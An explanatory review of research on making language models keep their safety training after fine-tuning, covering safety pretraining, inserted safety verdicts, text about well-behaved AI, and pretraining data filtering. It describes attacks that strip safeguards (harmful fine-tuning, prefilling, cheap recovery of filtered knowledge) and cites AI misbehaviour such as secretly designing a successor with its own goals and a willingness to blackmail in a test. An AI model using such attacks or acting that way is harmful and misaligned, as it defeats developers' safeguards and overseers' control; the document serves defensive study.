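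The amount of computation that screening requires could matter to a service with many customers. Li and colleagues needed half an hour on one graphics processor to score Alpaca with their own method, but six hours on eight processors with SEAL. Bach and colleagues reported that their method required 51% extra computation. Hu and colleagues also built a version of the scheduler in which a small neural network assigns the weights. They trained it on film reviews and applied it to news articles without retraining, and the harmful score was 2.8%. A provider could presumably train such a network once and use it for many customers, though it would need to check that the network still works on very different data.

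None of this stops an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, because the attacker controls the fine-tuning. Honest users of open-weight models can still apply these methods to their own data, and have good reason to, because even harmless samples can do a lot of damage. But the developer's only protection against deliberate misuse is training before release, the stage at which D2D worked worst.

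## Does safety text last longer if it is added during pretraining?

D2D added its rewritten answers in a short extra round of fine-tuning, after the model had finished its safety training. A developer who controls the whole process can add safety text much earlier, during pretraining. Pretraining data can include billions of tokens of safety text, spread across every subject it covers.

There are two main reasons to expect early text to last longer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, propose what they call the Outer Onion Hypothesis. On this view, safety training changes only the outer layers of a model's behaviour, and whatever the model absorbed early in pretraining forms a core that is much harder to change. Refusals then act as a cover over harmful habits, and fine-tuning can strip the cover off. If the core is safer, there is less harm to expose. The other reason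 is practice. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, expect a safety habit to become more deeply ingrained if the model repeats it across a huge variety of texts than if it meets the habit only in chat training. (This is a different group from the one that filtered samples by their internal representations.)

The D2D results suggest that safety text does not last longer when it is added during pretraining. If the latest training influences a model most, text from pretraining should lose its effect first. The onion argument also has little bearing on a determined attacker, because harmful samples teach the model to comply, whatever lies under its refusals. Early safety text might therefore help a good deal against benign fine-tuning and much less against a deliberate attack. The experiments so far mostly fit that pattern.

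### SafeLM's rewritten web

Maini and colleagues built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and published the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They prepared its pretraining text as follows:

1. Have two classifiers score each document for harmfulness on a scale that starts at 0 for safe text and ends at 5, and use the higher of the two scores.
2. Rewrite documents that score from 1 to 3 so that they keep the facts but explain the context and the risks.
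3. Turn documents that score 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and says why.
4. Rewrite those dialogues again as moral lessons in the style of educational web pages.
5. Mark unsafe text by inserting a special warning token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length.

In one example of the second step, Llama-3.1-8B turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The model rewrote text in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. In the refusal dialogues, Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with assorted names and occupations, which should make refusals depend less on the usual chat format.

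A procedure called SafeBeam uses the warning token while the model is writing an answer. It keeps several possible continuations at once and estimates how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It drops the half in which the token is most likely, then chooses among the rest in the usual way.

Before any safety training, the standard model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%, so the core did seem to be safer. Both then went through the same kind of instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to answer requests and here included safety examples. This brought attack success close to zero for every version. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the differences came back:

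| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tokens | 8.4% |

Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate by 10.2 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 5.1 for the moral lessons. Maini and colleagues say that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but these figures don't support that. The order in which the texts were added also affects the comparison, since each type had less harm left to prevent than the one before it.

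The 8.4% figure also seems to depend on SafeBeam, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out, so the 20.0% figure is probably the better guide for an open-weight release.

Maini and colleagues compared a model given warning tokens during pretraining with one given them only during instruction tuning. After the maths fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second. However, the 8% matches the result for the full method, so the first model had apparently also been trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons, while the second started from standard pretraining. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the timing of the tokens alone.

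They did not fine-tune SafeLM on harmful samples. Li and colleagues later did, and its attack success rate rose above 75%.

### When should the safety text start?

In January 2026, Sam, Goyal and colleagues, including several of SafeLM's developers, posted a study of timing, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They used the same kinds of safety text and the same model size as SafeLM, and pretrained on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained on safety text from the start. Two others started with safe documents only and switched to the mixture with safety text after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth was trained on safe documents alone throughout. The 20% model was therefore trained on 120 billion tokens before the first refusal appeared in its data, and on 480 billion afterwards.

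All four models went through the same instruction tuning and then one epoch on GSM8K. Sam and colleagues tested them with SafeBeam and with standard decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten likeliest. After the maths fine-tuning, the best starting point was:

- about 20% of the way through pretraining, with standard decoding
- the very beginning, with SafeBeam

The paper reports attack success rates only in charts. The axes run to 6% for the instruction-tuned models and to 60% for the same models after one epoch of fine-tuning on harmless maths data, which gives a rough idea of how much damage that fine-tuning could do. The first version's abstract concludes that introducing safety text earlier generally makes models more robust. The revised version makes the more cautious claim that the best timing depends on the setting.

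Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may need some general knowledge of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules from safety text. They suggest that SafeBeam is different because it relies on a precise link between the warning token and harmful content, which longer training strengthens. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish safe text from harmful text using only the model's internal activity. The probes worked best on the model trained on tagged safety text from the start. That model wasn't the safest under standard decoding, so a clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse.

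Sam and colleagues varied when the safety text began but not when it ended, so all three models that received it were still being trained on it in the last stretch of pretraining. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effects of early safety text last after the text stops. Starting earlier also meant more safety text in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more text did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would give one model a fixed amount of safety text in the first fifth of pretraining and another model the same amount in the last fifth.

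The error margins in the charts seem to come from sampling several answers from each model, not from repeating the pretraining, so some of the difference between starting the safety text at 0% and at 20% of pretraining could be luck. As with SafeLM, the later fine-tuning used harmless data.

### Teaching a model to check its own writing

Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, leaves the original documents as they are and adds a running commentary on whether they are safe. It works like this:

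1. Split each document into sentences, and join neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words.
2. Have a small classifier label each segment. Li and colleagues used a version of Qwen3Guard with 600 million parameters.
3. Insert the verdict directly after the segment, between two markers that set it apart from the text. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence.
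4. After an unsafe verdict, add the token that signals the end of a text.
5. Put the segments back together in their original order and pretrain on the result as usual.
6. Treat the answers in the later chat training in the same way, and begin each answer with a verdict on the user's request.

The model learns to predict the verdicts along with the rest of the text, so it also produces them when it writes. In training, an unsafe verdict always came just before the end of a text, so the model tends to stop after writing one. In one test, Li and colleagues asked the model how to break into a car and supplied the first few words of a helpful answer. The model continued briefly, labelled the text unsafe in the category of non-violent illegal acts, and stopped.

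SafeLM's warning tokens are placed at random positions, so one can appear before the harmful passage it is meant to flag. Because a verdict always comes after the passage it refers to, the model can interrupt itself under standard decoding, without a procedure like SafeBeam.

A developer that can afford to pretrain a model can also afford the labelling. Li and colleagues say their system can process 100 billion tokens in about 3,200 hours of Nvidia H200 processor time.

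They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it on a public mixture of chat data that included safety examples. They compared it with a standard model that had the same training without the verdicts, and with SafeLM, which was trained on about six times as much text. All three refused nearly all direct harmful requests at first.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for several epochs, either on GSM8K maths problems or on harmful requests with harmful answers. The reflection model's attack success rate was 0% after the maths problems and 7% after the harmful samples. The standard model and SafeLM were both above 75% after the same harmful samples, and SafeLM was still above 60% with SafeBeam switched on. The reflection model's rate stayed low as the attack continued.

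Li and colleagues told the grader to count vague or partial help, and even a willingness to comply, as a successful attack. Some of the successful attacks on such small models were probably of little use to anyone, but the same rule applied to all three models.

### Was it the early training that helped?

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, Li and colleagues also trained models with verdicts at only one of the two stages. They tested all the versions with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This attack doesn't change the model's weights.

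| Where the verdicts appeared | Attack success rate under prefilling |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Chat training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

The second row is evidence against the idea that the effects of early safety training last. The verdicts seemed to work immediately after pretraining, when the reflection model completed 2.9% of a set of harmful prompts and the standard model completed 9.9%. But after chat training without verdicts, a model that had seen them during 100 billion tokens of pretraining was no visibly safer under this attack than a model that had never seen one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between web text and chat data, and conclude that the later training has to use the same format.

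Adding verdicts during pretraining helped when chat training also included them. Models trained on verdicts at both stages were safer under prefilling than models trained on them in chat training alone. They were also better at recognizing harmful text, catching 91% of unsafe answers instead of 80%, with slightly more false alarms.

The most direct evidence on durability comes from comparing the same models after fine-tuning. Both kinds of model stayed safe after fine-tuning on the maths problems. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model that had learned the habit only in chat training lost it quickly, while the model that had also practised it in pretraining kept it for much longer. This supports the argument from practice, but the second model had also read vastly more verdicts, so the benefit could come from practising more rather than practising earlier. A developer may not care which it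 is, since only pretraining has room for that many verdicts.

The advantage of adding verdicts during pretraining may shrink in larger models. Li and colleagues tried sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and models given verdicts only in chat training improved rapidly with size at recognizing harmful text. Models given verdicts in both pretraining and chat training still did better at every size. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer of a larger model might get much of the benefit by adding verdicts only to the later part of pretraining. They tested the different sizes with attacks on the prompt and the start of the answer, not with fine-tuning.

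### Without the provider's help

The 0% and 7% figures assume a fine-tuning service, and Li and colleagues gave the provider two extra measures:

- It mixes a very small number of samples from the model's original chat training, such as 30, into the customer's data.
- When the model is in use, it adds the marker that opens a verdict to the end of every prompt, so that the model has to begin its answer with a verdict.

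The second measure resembles the trigger words that Qi and colleagues used to hide harmful behaviour, but it has the opposite purpose. The prompts in the customer's samples don't end with the marker, so training on them does less to change how the model responds to prompts that do. The provider then adds the marker to prompts to elicit the model's earlier behaviour.

When Li and colleagues removed both measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on the maths problems, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on the harmful samples. The 79.5% rate is about as bad as the results for the models without verdicts. In one answer, an attacked model gave general instructions for making a computer virus and wrote no verdict.

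The standard model and SafeLM also had samples from their own chat training mixed in, and both still failed, so the two measures weren't the whole defence either. The low rates seem to require both a habit learned in pretraining and a provider that keeps prompting for it. Li and colleagues removed the two measures together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. If most of the effect came from the marker, a provider could protect customers without changing their data.

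A richer kind of reflection, in which each verdict came with a short hint about what the next segment would say, made the model harder to attack through its prompts. But fine-tuning it on maths problems with no reflections in the data still raised the attack success rate from 0% to 33.5%.

Safety Reflection Pretraining is therefore a promising defence for a fine-tuning service. It does little to protect an open-weight model from someone willing to train it on harmful samples, and Li and colleagues say that it fails in this setting. They designed it partly in response to a synthetic medical experiment in which models trained on entirely safe text learned to give harmful answers. That result is also a problem for filtering.

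### Text about well-behaved AI

Another approach is to change what a model reads about AI itself. Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that is told it is an AI may act accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea in January 2026 by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They differed only in what they read about AI:

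- The first read ordinary web text.
- The second read the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- The third read ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well.

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. They took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chose to do and why it rejected the alternative.

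Tice and colleagues measured misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. They wrote 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a tempting but unacceptable one, such as secretly designing a successor to share the model's own goals. These questions don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the results can't be compared with attack success rates.

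Straight after pretraining, the model whose training data included the documents about good behaviour chose the unacceptable action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on ordinary text and 31% for the one trained on filtered text. On a second set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues wrote no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

The difference also persisted after post-training, the instruction and safety training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% with the added documents and 34% without them. Tice and colleagues then trained these models further, on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and each model's rate stayed roughly the same.

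Their comparison of different starting points gives mixed support to the idea that early text lasts longer. In two extra models, they added the documents about good behaviour only in midtraining (roughly the last tenth of pretraining, with higher-quality data) or only in a final round that made up about 1% of the training. These are the rates at which each model chose the unacceptable action when the prompt said that it was an AI:

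| When the model read about well-behaved AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Only in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Only in the final 1% | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Adding the text late had the strongest immediate effect, as the recency argument predicts, but more of that effect was lost in post-training. The rate rose by about 14 points in both models trained on the documents late, and by only 3 points in the model trained on them throughout. This is some evidence that the effect lasts better with early or repeated exposure. Yet one of the late models had a final result close to that of the model trained on the documents throughout, with less than a tenth as many added tokens. A developer with an existing pretrained model could add the text at the end and get most of the benefit without starting again.

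Here too, the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. After post-training, the model trained on the documents only during midtraining did worse than both the one trained on them throughout and the one trained on them at the very end. Neither argument predicts this result, so chance may have contributed.

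### Harmful fine-tuning removed the advantage

Tice and colleagues also checked whether their added text prevented emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned each of the four models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. These datasets paired innocent requests with subtly harmful answers.

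All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each dataset, and no choice of pretraining text gave consistently better results. For example, after fine-tuning on financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that the effect persists. Ordinary post-training is meant to produce a helpful and safe assistant, so it mostly reinforces what the added text teaches, or at least doesn't oppose it. Programming tasks and multiple-choice questions have little to do with how an AI ought to behave, whereas bad advice teaches the opposite of the added text. A model can keep its good habits through billions of tokens of neutral or reinforcing training and still lose them to a small dataset that contradicts them. The test with bad advice is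 therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights.

In September 2026, several of the same researchers tried a more targeted kind of text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) combined early text with the idea behind inoculation prompting. The researchers invented a new token to name a "quarantine" setting and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to these documents, AI systems may give harmful answers inside the setting, for safety research, but behave normally outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that placed it in the quarantine setting, and tested it without that prompt.

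The share of risky answers to similar questions was 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no special documents in pretraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the average was 17% instead of 41%. The prompt alone did not help a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the documents contributed something. But ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special pretraining, reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. The benefits also didn't reliably extend to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that merely resembled the quarantine prompt could bring back some of the bad behaviour.

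The method also works only if the quarantine prompt is present during the harmful fine-tuning. A developer can add the prompt when its own training data may contain bad examples, but someone who wants a harmful model has no reason to.

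## Is removing harmful text more durable than adding protective text?

Documents about well-behaved AI changed how Tice and colleagues' models behaved, but a small set of bad advice undid the change. Protective text generally has this weakness because the model keeps any dangerous knowledge it learned in pretraining, and the added text only affects how it uses that knowledge. A developer can instead remove the documents that contain the knowledge, so the model never learns it.

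Removing harmful text and training a model to refuse can produce the same behaviour until an attacker fine-tunes the model. Suppose neither of two models will explain how to make a certain virus spread more easily. The first was trained on hundreds of papers on the subject and then trained to refuse, while the second was trained on none. An attacker fine-tunes both on ten harmful samples, the number Qi and colleagues used. The first model only has to learn to comply, and it will then answer questions on every dangerous subject it learned about in training. The second also starts to comply, but its answers are guesses. To make it useful, the attacker has to teach it the facts, and ten samples contain only enough to answer ten questions.

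Filtering should therefore make an attack require much more data and training. Experiments so far suggest that it does, although the attack can still be cheap to run.

### Removing biology from the pretraining text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, they used a public collection of 24,453 papers on subjects such as virology, and WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the same kind of knowledge.

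Their filter works in stages:

1. Have a language model list the technical terms in the papers, then drop terms that are also common in ordinary biology. This left 6,178 terms.
2. Search every pretraining document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the dataset, which was the case for about 92% of documents.
3. Either remove the remaining documents outright, or send them to a small classifier that judges what they are about and removes only those it flags.

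The word search takes little computation, and the classifier processes only the few documents that fail it. The most compute-intensive version of the filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In a test on labelled documents, the word search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but about half of what it caught was harmless. The classifier removed a document if any part of it had even a 1% chance of being relevant. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities.

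Measuring what a model doesn't know was difficult. Three other language models answered 32% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing gives 25% on either version.

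| Test | No filtering | Word search only | Word search, plus classifier in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed at most about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a smaller effect at Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third.

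The conditions favoured the filter because its terms came from the same collection of papers that the test's creators used to write questions. In practice, a developer has to guess which facts an attacker will want.

### Ten thousand steps of harmful training

To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the papers the filter was designed to exclude. They trained for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, updating all the weights in two of the runs and using LoRA in the other two. By their count, this was longer than any earlier attack of its kind on a protected model with at least a billion parameters. The filtered models resisted the attack better than any alternative they tested.

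The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining. It trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity and harmless text leaves it unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues said filtering was more than ten times as durable as such methods, since attackers had typically undone earlier defences within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The contrast was even clearer when the researchers repeated the attack with benign data. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly stopped circuit breaking from working, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test. This makes sense if the filtered models never learned the virology, because unrelated Wikipedia articles can weaken a model's tendency not to answer but can't teach it virology. Benign fine-tuning on medical papers might produce a different result.

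These results are not directly comparable with the attack success rates of CTRL or D2D. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training and did not refuse anything, and the researchers measured what the models knew. A filtered model would still need safety training to decline dangerous requests on every subject the filter left in.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same experiment less favourably, saying it shows that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that renting the computing for one such run would cost about $50. That is about 250 times the price of the 10-sample attack on GPT-3.5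 Turbo, but almost anyone could still afford it.

For an attacker, getting the data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This argument is reasonable but hard to quantify. Much of the WMDP money paid for expert judgement about which papers matter, and the papers themselves came from a public database. A filter built to delete dangerous documents could also find them for someone who wants to train on them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed.

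### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it after reading it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from summaries of papers in the excluded collection. The filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. An attacker could therefore get around much of the protection by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring for a strong model, because it might explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone.

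Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using information in the prompt, so filtering and circuit breaking cover different weaknesses. Combining them also helped against prompts that included 16 solved examples, where filtering alone had done worse than circuit breaking. But no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding text on top of the filtering, but this brought no clear benefit over filtering alone. They had Claude rewrite the excluded papers with false information, subtly in one version and almost to the point of nonsense in another, and mixed these papers into the last stage of pretraining. They hoped that a model with false beliefs about the subject would be harder to teach than one with none. The false papers seemed to slow the attack slightly on the multiple-choice test. On the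 other tests, they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### Protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, published a test of filtering on a different kind of model, the protein language model, which reads sequences of amino acids instead of words. It learns to fill in amino acids that are hidden during training, which also gives it some ability to predict how a mutation would affect a protein. Such models are useful in medicine but could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers often release the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

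Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their strictest filter removed 4.8% of the dataset: all viral proteins and any close relatives. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the dataset.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely affected them on others. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter raised average loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which is about a 17% increase in perplexity. On other proteins, the loss changed by less than 0.01 at every size. Filtering hurt larger models more, because unfiltered models improve on viral proteins much faster with size than filtered ones. Scaling from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved a filtered model's predictions of the effects of viral mutations only 36% as much as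 an unfiltered model's, but 99% as much for other proteins.

The effect of filtering varied considerably between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the largest model's lost performance at predicting hidden amino acids. For some other families, including the one that contains influenza, filtering barely affected the model's predictions about mutations. Unfiltered models of this type are not very good with most viruses, so filtering had less ability to remove.

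Maiwald and colleagues tested how long the effect would last by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. These are the costs for the viral proteins that took the longest to recover, at $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 processor. The smaller models' costs come from applying the same rate to the paper's computing figures, which are given in exaFLOPs (a billion billion calculations each).

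| Model size (parameters) | Computation needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Performance recovered sooner on the proteins of most concern, those from human-infecting viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, it had recovered by the researchers' first check, at a cost of $2 or less.

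The cost of restoring a model rises with its size. Larger models learn more from each step but also have more to recover. If the cost kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one here would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That is a long way to extrapolate from five small models, each trained only once. Finding the data would be easy, since most viral protein sequences are public.

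When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its score for viral mutations rose enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one remained behind. Benign fine-tuning on a neighbouring subject can evidently restore part of what a filter removed, which the Wikipedia test in *Deep Ignorance* could not have shown.

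The AI Security Institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Its study and *Deep Ignorance* seem to disagree mostly because they apply different standards. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with other defences, which take far less training to undo, and gives no price for undoing the filter. In the Institute's study, Maiwald and colleagues ask what an attacker can afford, and estimate that someone with the right data could undo the filtering in either study for less than $100.

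### The filter in gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is the best-known case in which filtering seems to have failed. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Casper and colleagues cite the company's later tests as evidence that this filtering was ineffective.

Success seems to depend on how a developer carries out the filtering. It is unclear which detail went wrong when filtering failed, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. One plausible cause is that they only halved the relevant data. A model that reads half as many virology papers still reads many, and the most important facts probably appear in several of them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the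 loss of many harmless ones.

Although filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the larger model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this was true even after the company's researchers had fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could, and on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well. This limits what any single developer can achieve by filtering, since an attacker can download a model whose developer didn't filter.

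### Knowledge and willingness

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing text on an entire scientific or engineering field seems to build a fairly durable safeguard. Removing text on a narrow scientific topic does not, and neither does removing text to change a simpler tendency, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They leave open how well filtering works when harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer networks.

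O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a model can get precise technical knowledge only from the small share of documents that contain it, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on such information. Any model that can write fluently can be rude, and the ability to follow instructions includes following bad ones. Deleting examples of bad behaviour therefore doesn't make a model incapable of it, and a few harmful samples are enough to bring it out.

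They tested this on two of the models that Maini and colleagues had built for SafeLM, one pretrained on ordinary web text and one on web text with the harmful documents removed. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful samples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Maini and colleagues' own results were similar. After fine-tuning on maths, more attacks succeeded against their model trained only on safe documents than against the one trained on ordinary text.

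Removing examples of a tendency can also fail at later stages of training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) traced several odd traits of the company's Gemini model to training answers written by another model. These traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. For certain small groups of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. Replacing examples of a tendency can therefore work when removing them fails. This fits the results with SafeLM, where rewritten documents and refusals protected the model better than filtering alone.

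The protein study makes the other half of Casper and colleagues' conclusion look a little optimistic. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins, an entire field, from the training data, yet undoing the protection cost less than $80. Filtering out a whole field is more durable than the alternatives, but an attacker with suitable data can still afford to reverse it, at least in models of the sizes tested so far.

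### MedSafetyWorld

A model might also work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Li and colleagues, who developed the inserted safety verdicts of Safety Reflection Pretraining, built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld to test this. It contains invented facts about drugs and their effects on health. Each fact can run forwards, from a drug to its effect, or in reverse, from an effect to a drug that produces it:

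| Direction | Safe effect | Unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B leads to heart failure |
| Reverse | To lower blood pressure, use drug A | To cause heart failure, use drug B |

Only the reverse facts about unsafe effects count as harmful, because a reader could learn from them how to hurt someone. The forward facts about these effects are ordinary warnings that a patient or doctor would want to know.

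Li and colleagues pretrained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this world. They then trained them to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models refused direct requests for harm. The researchers attacked them either by writing the first word or so of the answer or by fine-tuning them on harmless data, and measured how often the attack succeeded:

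| Treatment of the harmful facts | Answer started by the attacker | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to describe the effect as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, along with all other text about unsafe effects | near 0% | near 0% |
| Removed, with safety verdicts inserted in the remaining text | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful facts wasn't enough, because the model could reconstruct them. It had learned that drug B leads to heart failure and, from the safe examples, how to state a fact in reverse. By combining the two, it produced the harmful answer, even though no pretraining document stated it.

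This supports Casper and colleagues' view that a filter has to cover a whole field. Removing one kind of statement left the underlying knowledge in place, while removing everything about unsafe effects brought attack success close to zero. But the broader filter also reduced the model's accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. The loss was so large partly because unsafe effects make up much of a world that contains only drugs and their effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, the excluded biology was a small part of a web-sized dataset, and the models' general knowledge barely declined.

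Rewriting did worse than removal here, whereas it did better in Maini and colleagues' experiment. This could be because knowing a harmful fact is different from being willing to help with a harmful request. Text rewritten as a warning may still connect the drug with the effect, so it can teach the harmful fact while disapproving of it. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model would go along with a harmful request, and an example of disapproval is useful for preventing that even if it mentions the facts.

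The inserted verdicts gave the best overall result, with 75.00% accuracy on safe questions, but the 2.2% figure applies only to benign fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' experiments on real text, harmful samples overcame the verdicts once the provider's extra measures were removed. An attacker can train away a model's habit of noticing its own mistakes, but could get very little about unsafe effects from the model whose training data never described them.

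### The case for keeping some bad text

Filtering out toxic text may even make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs to read some toxic text in order to form a clear internal concept of toxicity, which later training or steering can then suppress. (This is yet another group, at Harvard.)

Their argument starts from the way a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity. A network has more concepts than independent directions, so some of them overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure how much a concept overlaps with its closest neighbour:

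entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to a length of 1. A value of 0 means the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other concept's direction. At 0.9, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.9 units along some other concept's direction, perhaps one used in ordinary conversation.

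In a tiny artificial network, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on carefully cleaned data has a concept of toxicity that overlaps more with other concepts, and any attempt to suppress it does more damage to them.

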